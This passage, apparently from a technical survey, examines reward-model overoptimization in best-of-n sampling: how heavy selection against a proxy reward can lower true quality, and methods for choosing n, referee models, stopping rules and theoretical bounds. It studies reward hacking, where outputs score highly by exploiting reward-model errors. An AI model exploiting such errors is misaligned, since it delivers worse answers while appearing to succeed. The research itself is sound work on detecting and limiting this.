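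Overoptimization was worse with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. Some proxies lowered true reward from the second candidate onwards. With some of the noisy proxies, true reward stayed flat or fell and then rose at large n, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". Where true reward peaked, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same maximum as best-of-n and then stayed almost flat as n grew, so its benefit was protection against choosing too large an n.

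In slides for a later version of the paper, Khalaf and colleagues report that HedgeTune also reduced overoptimization on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam-style questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence about small sets, because they tuned on 200 multiple-choice science questions and tested on 4,041 others. They paired a model that could read images with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they controlled. In one version, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune, the only adjustable setting was the proxy's weight, which couldn't go below zero. When the proxy was right 40% of the time (about the rate for random guessing) or less, the tuned weight fell to zero and accuracy returned to the 63.4% the model achieved alone. Allowing a negative weight worked even better with very bad proxies, because an answer they scored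 highly was probably wrong.

So 200 questions were enough to recognize a useless proxy. It takes many more labels to recognize one that is useful in general but wrong about the top 1% of outputs.

### Several zeros and too few labels at the top

HedgeTune looks for a single zero, but there can be several. Best-of-n can have more than one turning point, as the earlier counterexample shows. For soft best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues do not guarantee a single peak, and they report numerical instability. A zero can also mark the lowest point of the curve, as it does in reward grokking. It is safer to plot the estimated curve over the whole range and compare every high point with both ends, including n = 1, which requires no extra labels.

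A shortage of labels at the top is harder to fix. Of 1,000 labelled outputs, only 10 are in the top 1%, but best-of-100 takes 63% of its outputs from there, so those ten labels largely determine the estimate. HedgeTune's formulas work for any n, so they can return a value far beyond what the labels support. Gui and colleagues advise against ever extending a rising curve past the number of candidates in the pool.

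It makes sense to use most labels on high-scoring outputs. For instance, labeling the top quarter of each large batch is enough to compare best-of-16 with best-of-64, because best-of-16 takes 99% of its outputs from that quarter and best-of-64 takes almost all of them. A few randomly chosen outputs also need labels, to measure the result without selection.

### Sampling error in the estimated peak

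The highest point on a measured curve is high partly by luck. Suppose eight settings are equally good and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest will then be 2.8 points too high on average. Estimates from the same batch rise and fall together, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Chance can also make a curve appear to peak when true quality never falls. When Gui and colleagues simulated Laplace noise, which can't make true quality fall, some curves still peaked before the largest n, even with 20,000 sets of candidates per setting. In their maths experiment, the 6-point fall described earlier has a 95% interval from 3.2 to 8.8 points. When they hid the problem but kept the usual format, accuracy peaked at 96 candidates and then fell by 0.8 points. The interval for that fall, from −0.7 to 2.3, includes zero, so the peak could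 be due to chance. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they allow for choosing the peak after seeing the whole curve.

An unbiased estimate of how well the chosen setting works requires prompts that weren't used to choose it. Gui and colleagues split each task's prompts in half. If the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were less accurate than average on one half, the researchers used that half to choose a limit on n and tested the limit on the other half. Lower accuracy among the top four answers reliably predicted where a limit would help, but no better than the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers did.

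A single split leaves fewer prompts for each purpose, and the result depends on which prompts land in each part. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) repeats the split many times. In its experiments with tuning on MMLU-Pro, the winner's score on the questions used to choose it could be inflated enough to change the decision about what to deploy. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same bias in randomized experiments, warns that no single correction suits every purpose, because removing the bias from an estimate sometimes conflicts with giving it a reliable margin of error.

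The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the fall in accuracy. Suppose that best-of-10 and best-of-100 each return one answer per prompt, and that on 20% of prompts exactly one of the two answers is correct. A 3-point difference in accuracy then needs almost 900 prompts to be two standard errors from zero, while a 6-point difference needs about 220. Averaging over subsets lowers these numbers somewhat, but it can't remove the variation between prompts. It is therefore usually better to spread labels over many prompts than to concentrate them on a few.

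The location of a broad peak is much less certain than its height. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' formula, any n between about 30 and 1,000 was within 5% of the maximum. With 500 prompts and one selected answer each, the standard error would be about 0.045 if the selected answers' gold rewards varied as much as those of ordinary answers. That is as large as the differences between these settings, so the estimated peak could be almost anywhere in the range. Choosing the wrong n within it would lose little true reward. A sensible choice is the smallest n that is statistically indistinguishable from the best one, because it saves computation and leaves some margin in case true reward starts to fall earlier than the labels suggest.

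### One setting or several

Tuning the setting on a new prompt's own true scores would be pointless, because anyone who had those scores could return the best candidate directly. Settings that vary between prompts must therefore depend on something known in advance, such as topic, length or estimated difficulty. In Gui and colleagues' tests, all the failures at the top of the ranking were in code generation, so a limit for code alone would have left the other tasks unaffected. But dividing the prompts into five equal groups makes each group's standard error about 2.2 times that of the full set, so separate settings are worthwhile only when the groups' curves clearly differ.

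Even with one setting for every prompt, the percentiles should be calculated within each prompt, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. If scores are pooled across prompts, the top percentiles may consist mostly of correct answers to easy prompts, which can hide that the top-scoring answers to hard prompts are usually wrong.

There may also be more than one true reward. Khattar and colleagues found that no single level of randomness in soft best-of-n gave both the largest number of safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of prediction error. Anyone with several true rewards has to decide how much each one matters before looking for a peak.

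A new reference policy, reward model or mix of prompts changes which outputs are at each percentile, which can move the peak. HedgeTune therefore has to be calibrated once for each system, although Khalaf and colleagues describe it as a one-time calibration. Wang and colleagues recommend updating the weights whenever the goal or the typical errors change, which is quick because it requires no retraining. The old setting is a reasonable starting point. To check it, one can label the answers selected for a few hundred new prompts at the current n, at a quarter of it and at n = 1.

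### Judge models as trusted scores

When human labels are too expensive, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model judge, or a stronger reward model that would cost too much to run on every request. Either model would score a fixed set of outputs once for calibration, instead of scoring n candidates for every request as it would if it replaced the proxy.

Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on a separate part of their data and used it in this way. When the first model selected the answers, the second model's scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected those scores to be too high at much larger n. The two models were trained on similar data, so they probably shared some errors, and strong selection by the first would eventually find answers that both models scored too highly.

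Judge errors that are unrelated to the proxy reward do limited harm. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, whatever their proxy reward, measured accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8 × true accuracy. Both peak at the same n, but measured differences between settings are a fifth smaller, so detecting them takes roughly 1.6 times as many labels.

Errors that the judge shares with the proxy are worse, because they move the peak. In a made-up case, let accuracy at proxy percentile u be

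0.4 + 0.4u − 0.6u¹⁹

Best-of-n accuracy is 0.4 + 0.4n/(n + 1) − 0.6n/(n + 19). The last term is the loss from wrong answers that fool the reward model, and this loss is large only near the top of the reward model's scores. The table shows what happens when the judge detects only part of it.

| Share of the loss detected | Estimated best n | Accuracy according to the judge | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
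| All | 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Half | 6 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| A quarter | 10 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| None | No limit | Approaches 0.80 | Approaches 0.20 |

The less of the loss the judge detects, the larger the recommended n and the better the results appear. When the judge detects a quarter of the loss, the chosen n gives a true accuracy slightly below the 0.57 achieved with no selection. More judge scores wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the wrong curve more precisely.

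A judge's overall rate of agreement with people can't rule this out, any more than a reward model's average accuracy can. A better test is to have people rate some of the answers selected at small, medium and large n, and compare their ratings with the judge's at each n. If the judge overrates the answers by the same amount at every n, its peak is still usable. If it overrates them more as n grows, the real peak is probably at a smaller n than the peak in the judge's scores.

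## Estimating the peak without trusted scores

Trusted scores may be too expensive, or may not exist yet for a new kind of prompt. Proxy rewards are always available because best-of-n computes them, but you can't locate the peak from them alone.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose that in one world, the average true reward at proxy percentile u equals u. In a second world, it equals u when u is at most 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The reference policy writes the same answers in both worlds, and the reward model gives them the same scores. Best-of-n has an expected true reward of n/(n + 1) in the first world and n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ in the second.

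| Candidates | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

More candidates always help in the first world, but in the second the peak is at n = 4. A rule that uses only the scores has to behave the same way in both, even if it stops at a different point for each prompt. Nine candidates would be a fair compromise, because the result falls at most 0.10 short of the best choice in either world. But picking nine requires knowing that these are the two possibilities. If the worthless region began at the 99th percentile instead, the peak would move to 9 or 10 candidates, again without any change in the scores.

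Every method without trusted scores therefore needs an assumption about how scores relate to quality, and works only where that assumption holds. Gui and colleagues tested one such assumption, that widely spread high scores are a warning sign, on their 65 combinations of task and reward model. The warning sign ranked a case where a limit on n helped above a case where it didn't 36% of the time, with an interval from 13% to 59%, so it was no better than guessing. Their measure based on labelled answers ranked the cases correctly 98% of the time.

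Best-of-Tails, a 2026 method, assumes something similar and selects more cautiously when the scores have a heavy tail. Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail is harmless if the answers in it are correct.

### Tail-tension early stopping

Yano and colleagues propose a rule for problems with checkable answers that needs no answer key. It assumes that one prompt's scores form two normally distributed groups, and that the group with the higher mean contains the correct answers. The rule works as follows:

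1. Draw and score at least 32 candidates.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
3. If the lower group doesn't have the larger spread, draw another candidate and fit again.
4. If it does, use the earlier formula for n* to estimate the crossover from the fitted means and standard deviations. Stop if the number of candidates drawn has reached this estimate, and otherwise continue.
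5. After stopping or reaching the planned maximum, return the candidate with the highest score.

The minimum of 32 is there because the approximation behind the formula is poor at small n. Even with a perfect fit, the rule stops too late, since the crossover lies well beyond the peak. In the earlier example of two equally common groups, it would stop at about 90 candidates, while the peak is at about 10.

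The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the fit. The two standard deviations in that example differ by 0.5. If the fitted difference were 0.6, the estimated crossover would be 23, and if it were 0.4, about 1,100. With 90 scores, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 even if we knew which answers were correct. The rule checks its condition after every candidate and stops the first time it holds, so noise probably makes it stop early more often than late, which may be an advantage given the formula's bias.

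Yano and colleagues tested the rule on the public dataset described earlier, using 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems cover maths, formal proofs and programming competitions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the six reward models, with a planned maximum of 8,192 candidates. "Falling" refers to the problems where accuracy drops at large n.

| Reward model | All problems: no stopping | All problems: with rule | Falling: fixed n = 32 | Falling: no stopping | Falling: with rule | Candidates saved, all problems |
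|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork, 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork, 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

On the problems where accuracy fell at large n, the rule was better than drawing all 8,192 candidates but much worse than always stopping at 32. It recovered between a quarter and a half of the accuracy lost between the best n tested and 8,192. These falls may be steeper than they would be on new samples, because Yano and colleagues presumably separated the problems by their measured curves, and because the result of drawing 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 depends heavily on the few top-scoring answers in that pool.

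Overall accuracy hardly changed with the three Skywork models, so small losses on the other problems must have roughly cancelled the gains. Results for a fifth reward model, RAMO, were consistent with this pattern, as the rule helped where accuracy fell but not where it kept rising.

The rule saves candidates, but a simpler method could achieve much of the same saving. With a planned maximum of 1,024, the rule saved 18% to 28% of candidates. Interpolating between the reported results suggests that ordinary best-of-n with that many fewer candidates on every problem would have come within 0.2 percentage points of the rule's accuracy. With a maximum of 8,192, the rule did better than this alternative for all four reward models, by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

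### When the higher group is the wrong one

A mixture of two normal distributions contains no information about which group is correct. Suppose the example's groups swap places, so that the incorrect answers have a mean of 1.5 and the correct ones have a mean of 0 and the larger spread. The overall distribution of scores stays the same. Accuracy now starts at 0.50, falls to 0.24 at about 10 candidates, recovers to 0.49 at 1,000 and eventually approaches 1. The rule would still stop at about 90 candidates, where accuracy is 0.31, although a single candidate or several thousand would be better.

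Yano and colleagues found that incorrect answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases. In 1.4% of all cases, the correct answers also had the larger spread, as in this example, so stopping could prevent a recovery. They suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least 1 point. This lowers the share of cases with that risk from 1.4% to 0.4% and keeps about four fifths of the cases where stopping should help.

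However, reward models score on different scales, so a fixed limit in points doesn't suit them all. For Llama-3-8B's answers to MATH problems, the average scores of correct and incorrect answers differed by about 7 points with one reward model and by 0.9 with another. The safeguard would do almost nothing for the first and would often turn the rule off for the second. A limit in standard deviations seems more sensible.

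In the other 9.7% of cases, incorrect answers had both the higher average score and the larger spread. If the scores are roughly normal, accuracy falls from the second candidate onwards. The rule never stops on these problems, because the group with the higher average also has the larger spread. Yano and colleagues don't count this as a harm, since the result matches ordinary best-of-n, but these are the problems where stopping would help most.

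A rule that waits for 32 candidates also can't prevent serious failures that happen earlier. In Gui and colleagues' tests on code generation, accuracy with three reward models was highest with a single candidate and had fallen by 8, 17 and 17 percentage points by 32 candidates. On such prompts, the rule can only limit further losses in accuracy.

The two groups may not exist. If nearly all of a prompt's answers are wrong, the mixture splits the wrong answers in two. Many real score distributions have a long tail of low scores, which the fit would probably describe as a wide lower group and a narrow upper one. The rule could then stop before a rare correct answer appears. The problem is more basic for open-ended tasks, such as summarizing or giving advice, where answers don't divide into correct and incorrect. The fit would still return two groups, but the crossover between them would have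 no clear meaning. Yano and colleagues restrict their method to checkable problems and leave open-ended tasks to future work.

### A second reward model as referee

Another approach, which works for any task, is to score the selected outputs with a second reward model that takes no part in selection. The first model selects an output at each n, and the chosen n is the one where the second model's average score stops rising. This assumes that the second model doesn't also overrate the answers that the first model overrates.

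As with human labels, the referee needs to score only the few candidates that beat every earlier one on the proxy. These scores are too noisy to show a peak for a single prompt, so the curve should be an average over many prompts. Averaging also means choosing one n for the whole system, which hardly optimizes against the referee. Using the referee's scores to choose each prompt's output would make the referee part of the proxy.

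*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, describes overoptimization as the gap between the optimized model's score and a held-out model's score. This gap is a poor signal for when to stop because, with ordinary random errors, it grows from the second candidate onwards, while true quality is still rising. A fall in the held-out model's score is a better signal.

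As with a judge model, errors that the referee shares with the first model move the apparent peak to a larger n. In the second world above, suppose the referee is right on average up to the 95th percentile. Above that, it rates half of the worthless answers as highly as the first model does and gives the other half 0. Its score then peaks at n = 6, where the true reward is 0.60, close to the best possible 0.62. If it overrates 90% of the worthless answers instead, its score peaks at n = 27, where the true reward has already fallen to 0.23. After that peak, the score dips by about 0.001, which is too small to notice, and then rises again.

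Training the two models on separate halves of the same dataset gives limited protection. The models are less likely to share errors that come from the particular sample of comparisons, but if annotators favoured lists in both halves, both models can learn to overrate lists. Yu and colleagues similarly cite evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. A referee with a different base model, different annotators or a different kind of evidence is more likely to make different errors.

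*MEND* (2026) includes cases where a referee, a scorer not used as the reward, succeeds and cases where it fails. The paper is about training image generators rather than selecting outputs, but the problem is the same. In two runs, a referee would have revealed over-optimization. The first trained the generator for 200 updates to raise its score from HPSv2.1, a model of human preferences. During the second hundred updates, that score kept rising while the score from a newer model, HPSv3, fell. In the second run, the reward was a predictor of how attractive an image is. Its score rose from 5.2 to 9.7, and every other scorer's score fell sharply.

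Training on a third reward, PickScore, gave no such warning:

| Updates | PickScore | HPSv3 | ImageReward | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.62 | −6.58 | −0.49 | 0.239 | 0.568 |
| 50 | 23.15 | 2.93 | 0.81 | 0.262 | 0.271 |
| 100 | 23.47 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.265 | 0.252 |
| 200 | 23.78 | 3.34 | 1.04 | 0.270 | 0.238 |

All three referees' scores kept rising while the images became much more alike, probably because each referee scores one image at a time and so can't detect a loss of variety. Adding more referees of the same kind wouldn't have helped. For someone who wants only one good image, the rising scores may have been accurate.

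*EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping signals for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of overoptimizing runs and also stopped 25% of healthy ones. The loss levelled off at about the same point in both kinds of run. When the signal was a separate evaluation, 98% of the stopped runs were overoptimizing, and only 1.5% of healthy runs were stopped by mistake. A good evaluation is closer to a set of trusted scores than to a second reward model, so a second reward model would probably do worse.

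*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained with a KL penalty. The detector relies on an assumption about what reward hacking looks like.

### Agreement between answers

When the candidates' final answers are easy to compare, agreement among them can provide a second signal of correctness. Self-consistency draws many solutions and returns the most common final answer, without a reward model. Adaptive-consistency does the same but stops sampling once the leading answer is unlikely to change. Both assume that the correct answer is the one the language model gives most often.

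*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with best-of-n on three sets of competition maths problems, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the average number of samples in brackets. The last column is the paper's own rule, which stops sampling when another candidate no longer seems worth generating.

| Language model | One answer | Self-consistency | Adaptive-consistency | Best-of-32 | Cost-based rule |
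|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.0 | 28.5 (16) | 27.8 (5.6) | 33.4 | 32.8 (15.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0 | 50.0 (16) | 49.3 (4.6) | 55.2 | 54.0 (6.5) |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0 | 92.0 (16) | 93.8 (3.8) | 95.5 | 94.8 (5.0) |

Adaptive-consistency came close to or beat full voting with at most about a third of the samples, but best-of-32 was more accurate than either. A strong reward model evidently adds information that voting lacks.

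Voting can't exploit a reward model's errors, but its accuracy can still peak and then fall as samples are added. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one 90% of the time on half of the problems and 40% of the time on the other half. Accuracy is 65.0% with one sample, 66.2% with three and 65.4% with five, and it approaches 50% with many more, because extra votes raise accuracy on the first half but lower it on the second. Wan and colleagues warn that wrong answers can agree, as most did on the AIME problem described earlier, and that agreement is hard to measure on open-ended tasks with many good answers.

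The voting rules that Wan and colleagues compare use agreement between answers to decide when a vote has settled. One could also use agreement to check for overoptimization of a reward model, by recording how often the best-of-n answer matches the majority answer at each n. A falling match rate would be a reason to label some outputs. It wouldn't prove overoptimization, because a good reward model is useful mainly on problems where the majority is wrong, and it has to disagree with the majority to get those right.

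### Rules that stop for cost

Several recent rules stop sampling when another candidate isn't worth the extra compute. These rules use the proxy reward as the goal, so a peak in true quality doesn't affect when they stop. Because they often stop early, they can be mistaken for protection against overoptimization.

The basic version comes from a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s, known as Pandora's box. Each box costs c to open and contains a random reward. The player can stop at any time and keep the best reward found. If all boxes follow the same known distribution, the best strategy is to continue until a reward reaches the threshold τ at which

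E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

Here v is the reward in the next box. The left side is the average amount by which v would exceed τ, so at the threshold the expected improvement is just enough to justify opening the box.

For language models, each box is a candidate and v is its proxy reward. If v is expressed as a percentile, the left side is (1 − τ)²/2, so τ = 1 − √(2c). The rule is then the acceptance threshold sampler described earlier, with its threshold set by the computation penalty c. The last two columns show the true reward in the two worlds from the start of this section.

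| Price per candidate | Threshold | Average draws | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0 |

In the second world, cheaper computation makes the answers worse. At the two lowest prices, the rule rejects every good answer and continues until it finds a worthless one.

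Real score distributions are unknown and differ between prompts. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, therefore estimate them during sampling. After a minimum number of candidates, their method fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the exponentiated scores. From this it estimates the prompt's 99th-percentile score, κ, and gives a candidate with score v the value

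min(2eᵛ / (eᵛ + e^κ), 1)

A candidate that scores 1 point below κ is worth 0.54, and any candidate at or above κ is worth 1. The method stops when the best value so far reaches a cautious estimate of Weitzman's threshold. Since no candidate is worth more than 1, the method always stops once it finds one that it places in the top 1%. This happens to limit optimization pressure even when computation is almost free, but the 1% cutoff is not based on where true quality peaks.

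Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 open-ended prompts with four language models and two reward models. To reach targets of at least 75% of the maximum value, it needed 15% to 35% fewer candidates than best-of-n. With the same average number of candidates, its best score was higher than best-of-n's in more than 54% of comparisons for most per-candidate penalties. These results are based on scores from the same reward model that selected the answers, so they show that the method finds high-scoring answers efficiently, but not that those answers are better.

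Yano and colleagues measured actual accuracy with five versions of the method. Accuracy peaked when the average number of candidates was between 32 and 128, then slowly declined, for example from 32.6% at 128 to 32.2% at 1,024. With the same average number of candidates, tail-tension stopping kept improving, reaching 34.5% at 4,096. That comparison leaves out ordinary best-of-n, which also kept improving on average with most of the reward models, so tail-tension stopping may not have caused the later gains.

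The rule in the *BEACON* table that penalises extra samples differs from Kalayci and colleagues' method mainly in assuming that a prompt's scores follow a single normal distribution. The rule draws three candidates, estimates the mean and spread, and continues while the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for another sample, up to 32 candidates. On the maths problems, its accuracy was only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points below that of best-of-32, and it used at most half as many candidates. This is good evidence that stopping early to limit sampling does little harm when a strong reward model selects from at most 32 candidates. Wan and colleagues state that their guarantee of optimality assumes accurate scores.

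These rules can be dangerous when scores are unusual. A score far above the rest usually ends the search, because further candidates are unlikely to beat it, and the rule returns that candidate. If the score is high because of an error, the error both stops the search and determines which answer is returned. A wide spread of scores makes Wan and colleagues' rule continue for longer, since the next candidate could be much better, but in tail-tension stopping, a wide spread among the lower-scoring answers is a reason to stop.

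Drawing candidates one at a time saves computation but makes users wait. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use at most two batches. After the first, their rule compares the expected improvement from a second batch with its price in computation and waiting time. If the best candidate so far is at percentile u, the expected improvement from N more is

N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1)

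The time the first batch took predicts how long the second will take, so the rule stops at a lower percentile after a slow first batch than after a fast one.

Suppose the best candidate in the first batch is at the 95th percentile. Another 20 candidates would raise the expected percentile of the best by 0.019, so they might be worth generating on a fast server. In the second world, they would lower the expected true reward from 0.95 to 0.34, because there is a 64% chance that at least one scores higher than the current best, and any candidate that does is worthless. When quality peaks early, users could get worse answers at quiet times because the server has capacity for more candidates.

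Jacobson and colleagues simulated server delays and used stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. They measured success by proxy percentile, and resource use as the number of candidates plus waiting time converted into candidates. When a batch's delay was proportional to its size and waiting time was weighted heavily, the rule matched best-of-40 with 28% lower resource use. A version that ignored the measured delay reduced resource use by 10%. When delay didn't depend on batch size, a second batch was rarely worth the wait, and the reduction nearly disappeared.

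Stopping rules based on compute are still useful below a limit set by another method. If a small set of trusted scores shows that quality doesn't drop with up to 16 candidates, any of these rules can determine when to stop before the sixteenth.

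## Setting the pressure in advance from the reward model's error and data

Before measuring a best-of-n curve, a team may already know roughly how accurate its reward model is, how often the reference policy gives a good answer, and how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Two theoretical results relate these facts to the right amount of optimization pressure, and both can help the team choose which values of n to test first.

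### Balancing missed answers against errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use two quantities to describe a prompt in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* The first is the reward model's mean squared error ε², the average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over the reference policy's ordinary outputs. Both rewards are assumed here to lie between 0 and 1.

The second quantity, C, measures coverage, which here means how often the reference policy produces the kind of answer one wants. (In the section on search, coverage meant the share of problems with at least one correct solution.) A large C means poor coverage. C is defined by comparison with a better policy. It is the average, over the better policy's outputs, of each output's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If answers are either right or wrong, and the better policy returns only the right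 ones, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, then C is 1 divided by the reference policy's share of right answers. For example, a reference policy that is right 10% of the time has C = 10.

Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough relative to C, the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of the better policy's by at most a constant times

C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

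The first term is the loss from not drawing a good enough answer, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from the reward model's errors, which increases with n.

The proof compares best-of-n with a hypothetical program that is given the better policy's probabilities and uses rejection sampling on the same n candidates to imitate that policy. The imitation is poor only if n is small relative to C, which gives the first term. Best-of-n always picks a candidate with at least as high a proxy reward as the program's choice, so any remaining loss must come from differences between proxy and true reward. Since best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw, the mean squared error of the selected outputs is at most nε², and their average error is at most ε√n.

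Without the logarithm and the constant, the bound is C/n + ε√n. Its derivative is −C/n² + ε/(2√n), which is zero at

n = (2C/ε)^(2/3)

With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, n is about 34. Halving the error or doubling C multiplies this by about 1.6.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Huang and colleagues prove a tighter bound in which exp(−n/C) replaces the first term. The chance of drawing no right answer shrinks exponentially with n, so fewer candidates are enough. In the same example, the simplified version of this bound is lowest at 22 or 23 candidates.

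### A rare answer with too high a score

Huang and colleagues also show that the √n growth is unavoidable for a guarantee based only on ε and C. Their example has three possible answers. With C = 10, ε = 0.1 and n = 34, it looks like this:

| Answer | Frequency | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 88.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.78 |
| Flawed | 1.5% | 0.42 | 1 |

The flawed answer is too rare to add much to the mean squared error, but it appears in 40% of batches of 34. Best-of-34 returns it whenever it appears and loses 0.58 compared with the good answer, which averages to a loss of 0.23 across all batches.

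For larger n, the same construction uses an answer with frequency 1/(2n) that the reward model overrates by ε√n. The answer gets rarer as its error grows, so its contribution to the mean squared error stays the same. At n = 100, the answer appears once in 200 draws on average and gets the top score despite having a true reward of 0. The loss can't grow further because the true reward can't go below 0.

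The example changes with n, however. For each n, some reward model with this error does about this much harm, but no single reward model has to follow the √n curve. With the reward model in the table, the loss from the flawed answer approaches 0.58 as n grows.

### Why the formula gives a scale and not a setting

At n = 34, the simplified bound is 0.88. A random answer from a model that is right 10% of the time falls short of perfect accuracy by 0.90, so the bound guarantees almost no improvement from selection. The simplified bound is also too low because it leaves out constants. With all the constants in the proof included, the bound for this example never falls below 1.26, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. Restoring only the omitted logarithm moves the balancing point from 34 to about 60.

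A more basic limitation is that a worst-case bound covers every reward model with the same ε, and those reward models can have very different peaks. Suppose again that 10% of answers are right. The following made-up reward models all have ε = 0.1:

| Reward model's errors | Accuracy at n = 34 | Accuracy at n = 100 | Best n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers score 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | No limit |
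| One answer in 100 is right but scores 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 | No limit |
| One answer in 100 is wrong but scores just above the right ones | 0.69 | 0.37 | 23 |

More candidates always help in the first two cases, but in the third, accuracy peaks at 0.73 and eventually falls to zero. Knowing only C and ε isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Still, 34 candidates would be a reasonable first guess in all three, and much better than 2 or 5,000. The formula is therefore useful as a reason to start testing at a few dozen candidates.

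The number of candidates also depends on which outputs one wants to match, and open-ended tasks have no natural line between good and bad answers. Matching the best tenth of the reference policy's outputs means C = 10, while matching the best hundredth means C = 100. With the same language model and reward model, the simplified formula gives 34 candidates for C = 10 and 159 for C = 100.

Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 answers per problem and tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. Their results show how much real reward models differ. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy from a single answer to best-of-8,192.

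| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | −6% | −12% | −4% |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +4% | +22% | +11% |
| Llama-based, 3B | +12% | +58% | +27% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +13% | +64% | +30% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 candidates was less accurate than taking a single candidate for all three language models. With some of the stronger reward models, accuracy never fell as the number of candidates increased. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem in detail and found that ArmoRM scored the best right answer higher than every wrong one. On such a problem, best-of-n is always correct with enough candidates, whatever the reward model's average error. They acknowledge that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in cases like this.

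Using the formula also requires finding ε and C, which takes true rewards for a sample of ordinary outputs. Someone who has those rewards can usually do better by estimating the best-of-n curve directly, at least for moderate n. The formula makes more sense when ε and C come from elsewhere, such as tests on a similar task.

### A different measure of error gives a different n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to squared error because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 changes ε but not the answers that best-of-n selects. They also question whether people's preferences define a numerical true reward, since the training data are usually comparisons.

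They measure quality by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than an ordinary one from the reference policy. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two ordinary outputs, counting half an error if only one of the two rewards has a tie. With this pairwise error e, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound becomes C/n + ne. The harm now grows in proportion to n instead of √n, and the two terms balance at

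n = √(C/e)

This measure does better on the first reward model in the table of made-up cases. That model's scores are all off by 0.1, but it orders every pair correctly, so e = 0 and the formula correctly sets no limit on n. The other two models have almost the same pairwise error, 0.010 and 0.011, so the formula gives 32 and 30 candidates, even though one model has no peak and the other peaks at 23. Pairwise error, like squared error, doesn't distinguish a right answer scored too low from a wrong answer scored too high.

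The bound is also weak at realistic error rates. If the reward model misorders 10% of pairs and C = 10, the balance is at 10 candidates. The simplified bound there equals 2, although win rates can't differ by more than 1.

How close best-of-n can come to the best possible guarantee depends on the measure. For expected true reward, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n can fall short of that guarantee even with the best choice of n, and that their method, InferenceTimePessimism, closes the gap. For win rate, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with the right n achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor.

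A third measure, the reward model's largest error, doesn't give a finite best n. The earlier regret bound from Aminian and colleagues for ordinary best-of-n depends on this error, which doesn't grow with n, so minimizing the bound would mean drawing unlimited candidates whatever the reward model.

### How much pressure the training data can support

Aouad and colleagues start from the amount of data instead of the reward model's error. They ask how much true reward can rise if the reward model is trained on M comparisons and the selected outputs may move up to K nats from the reference policy.

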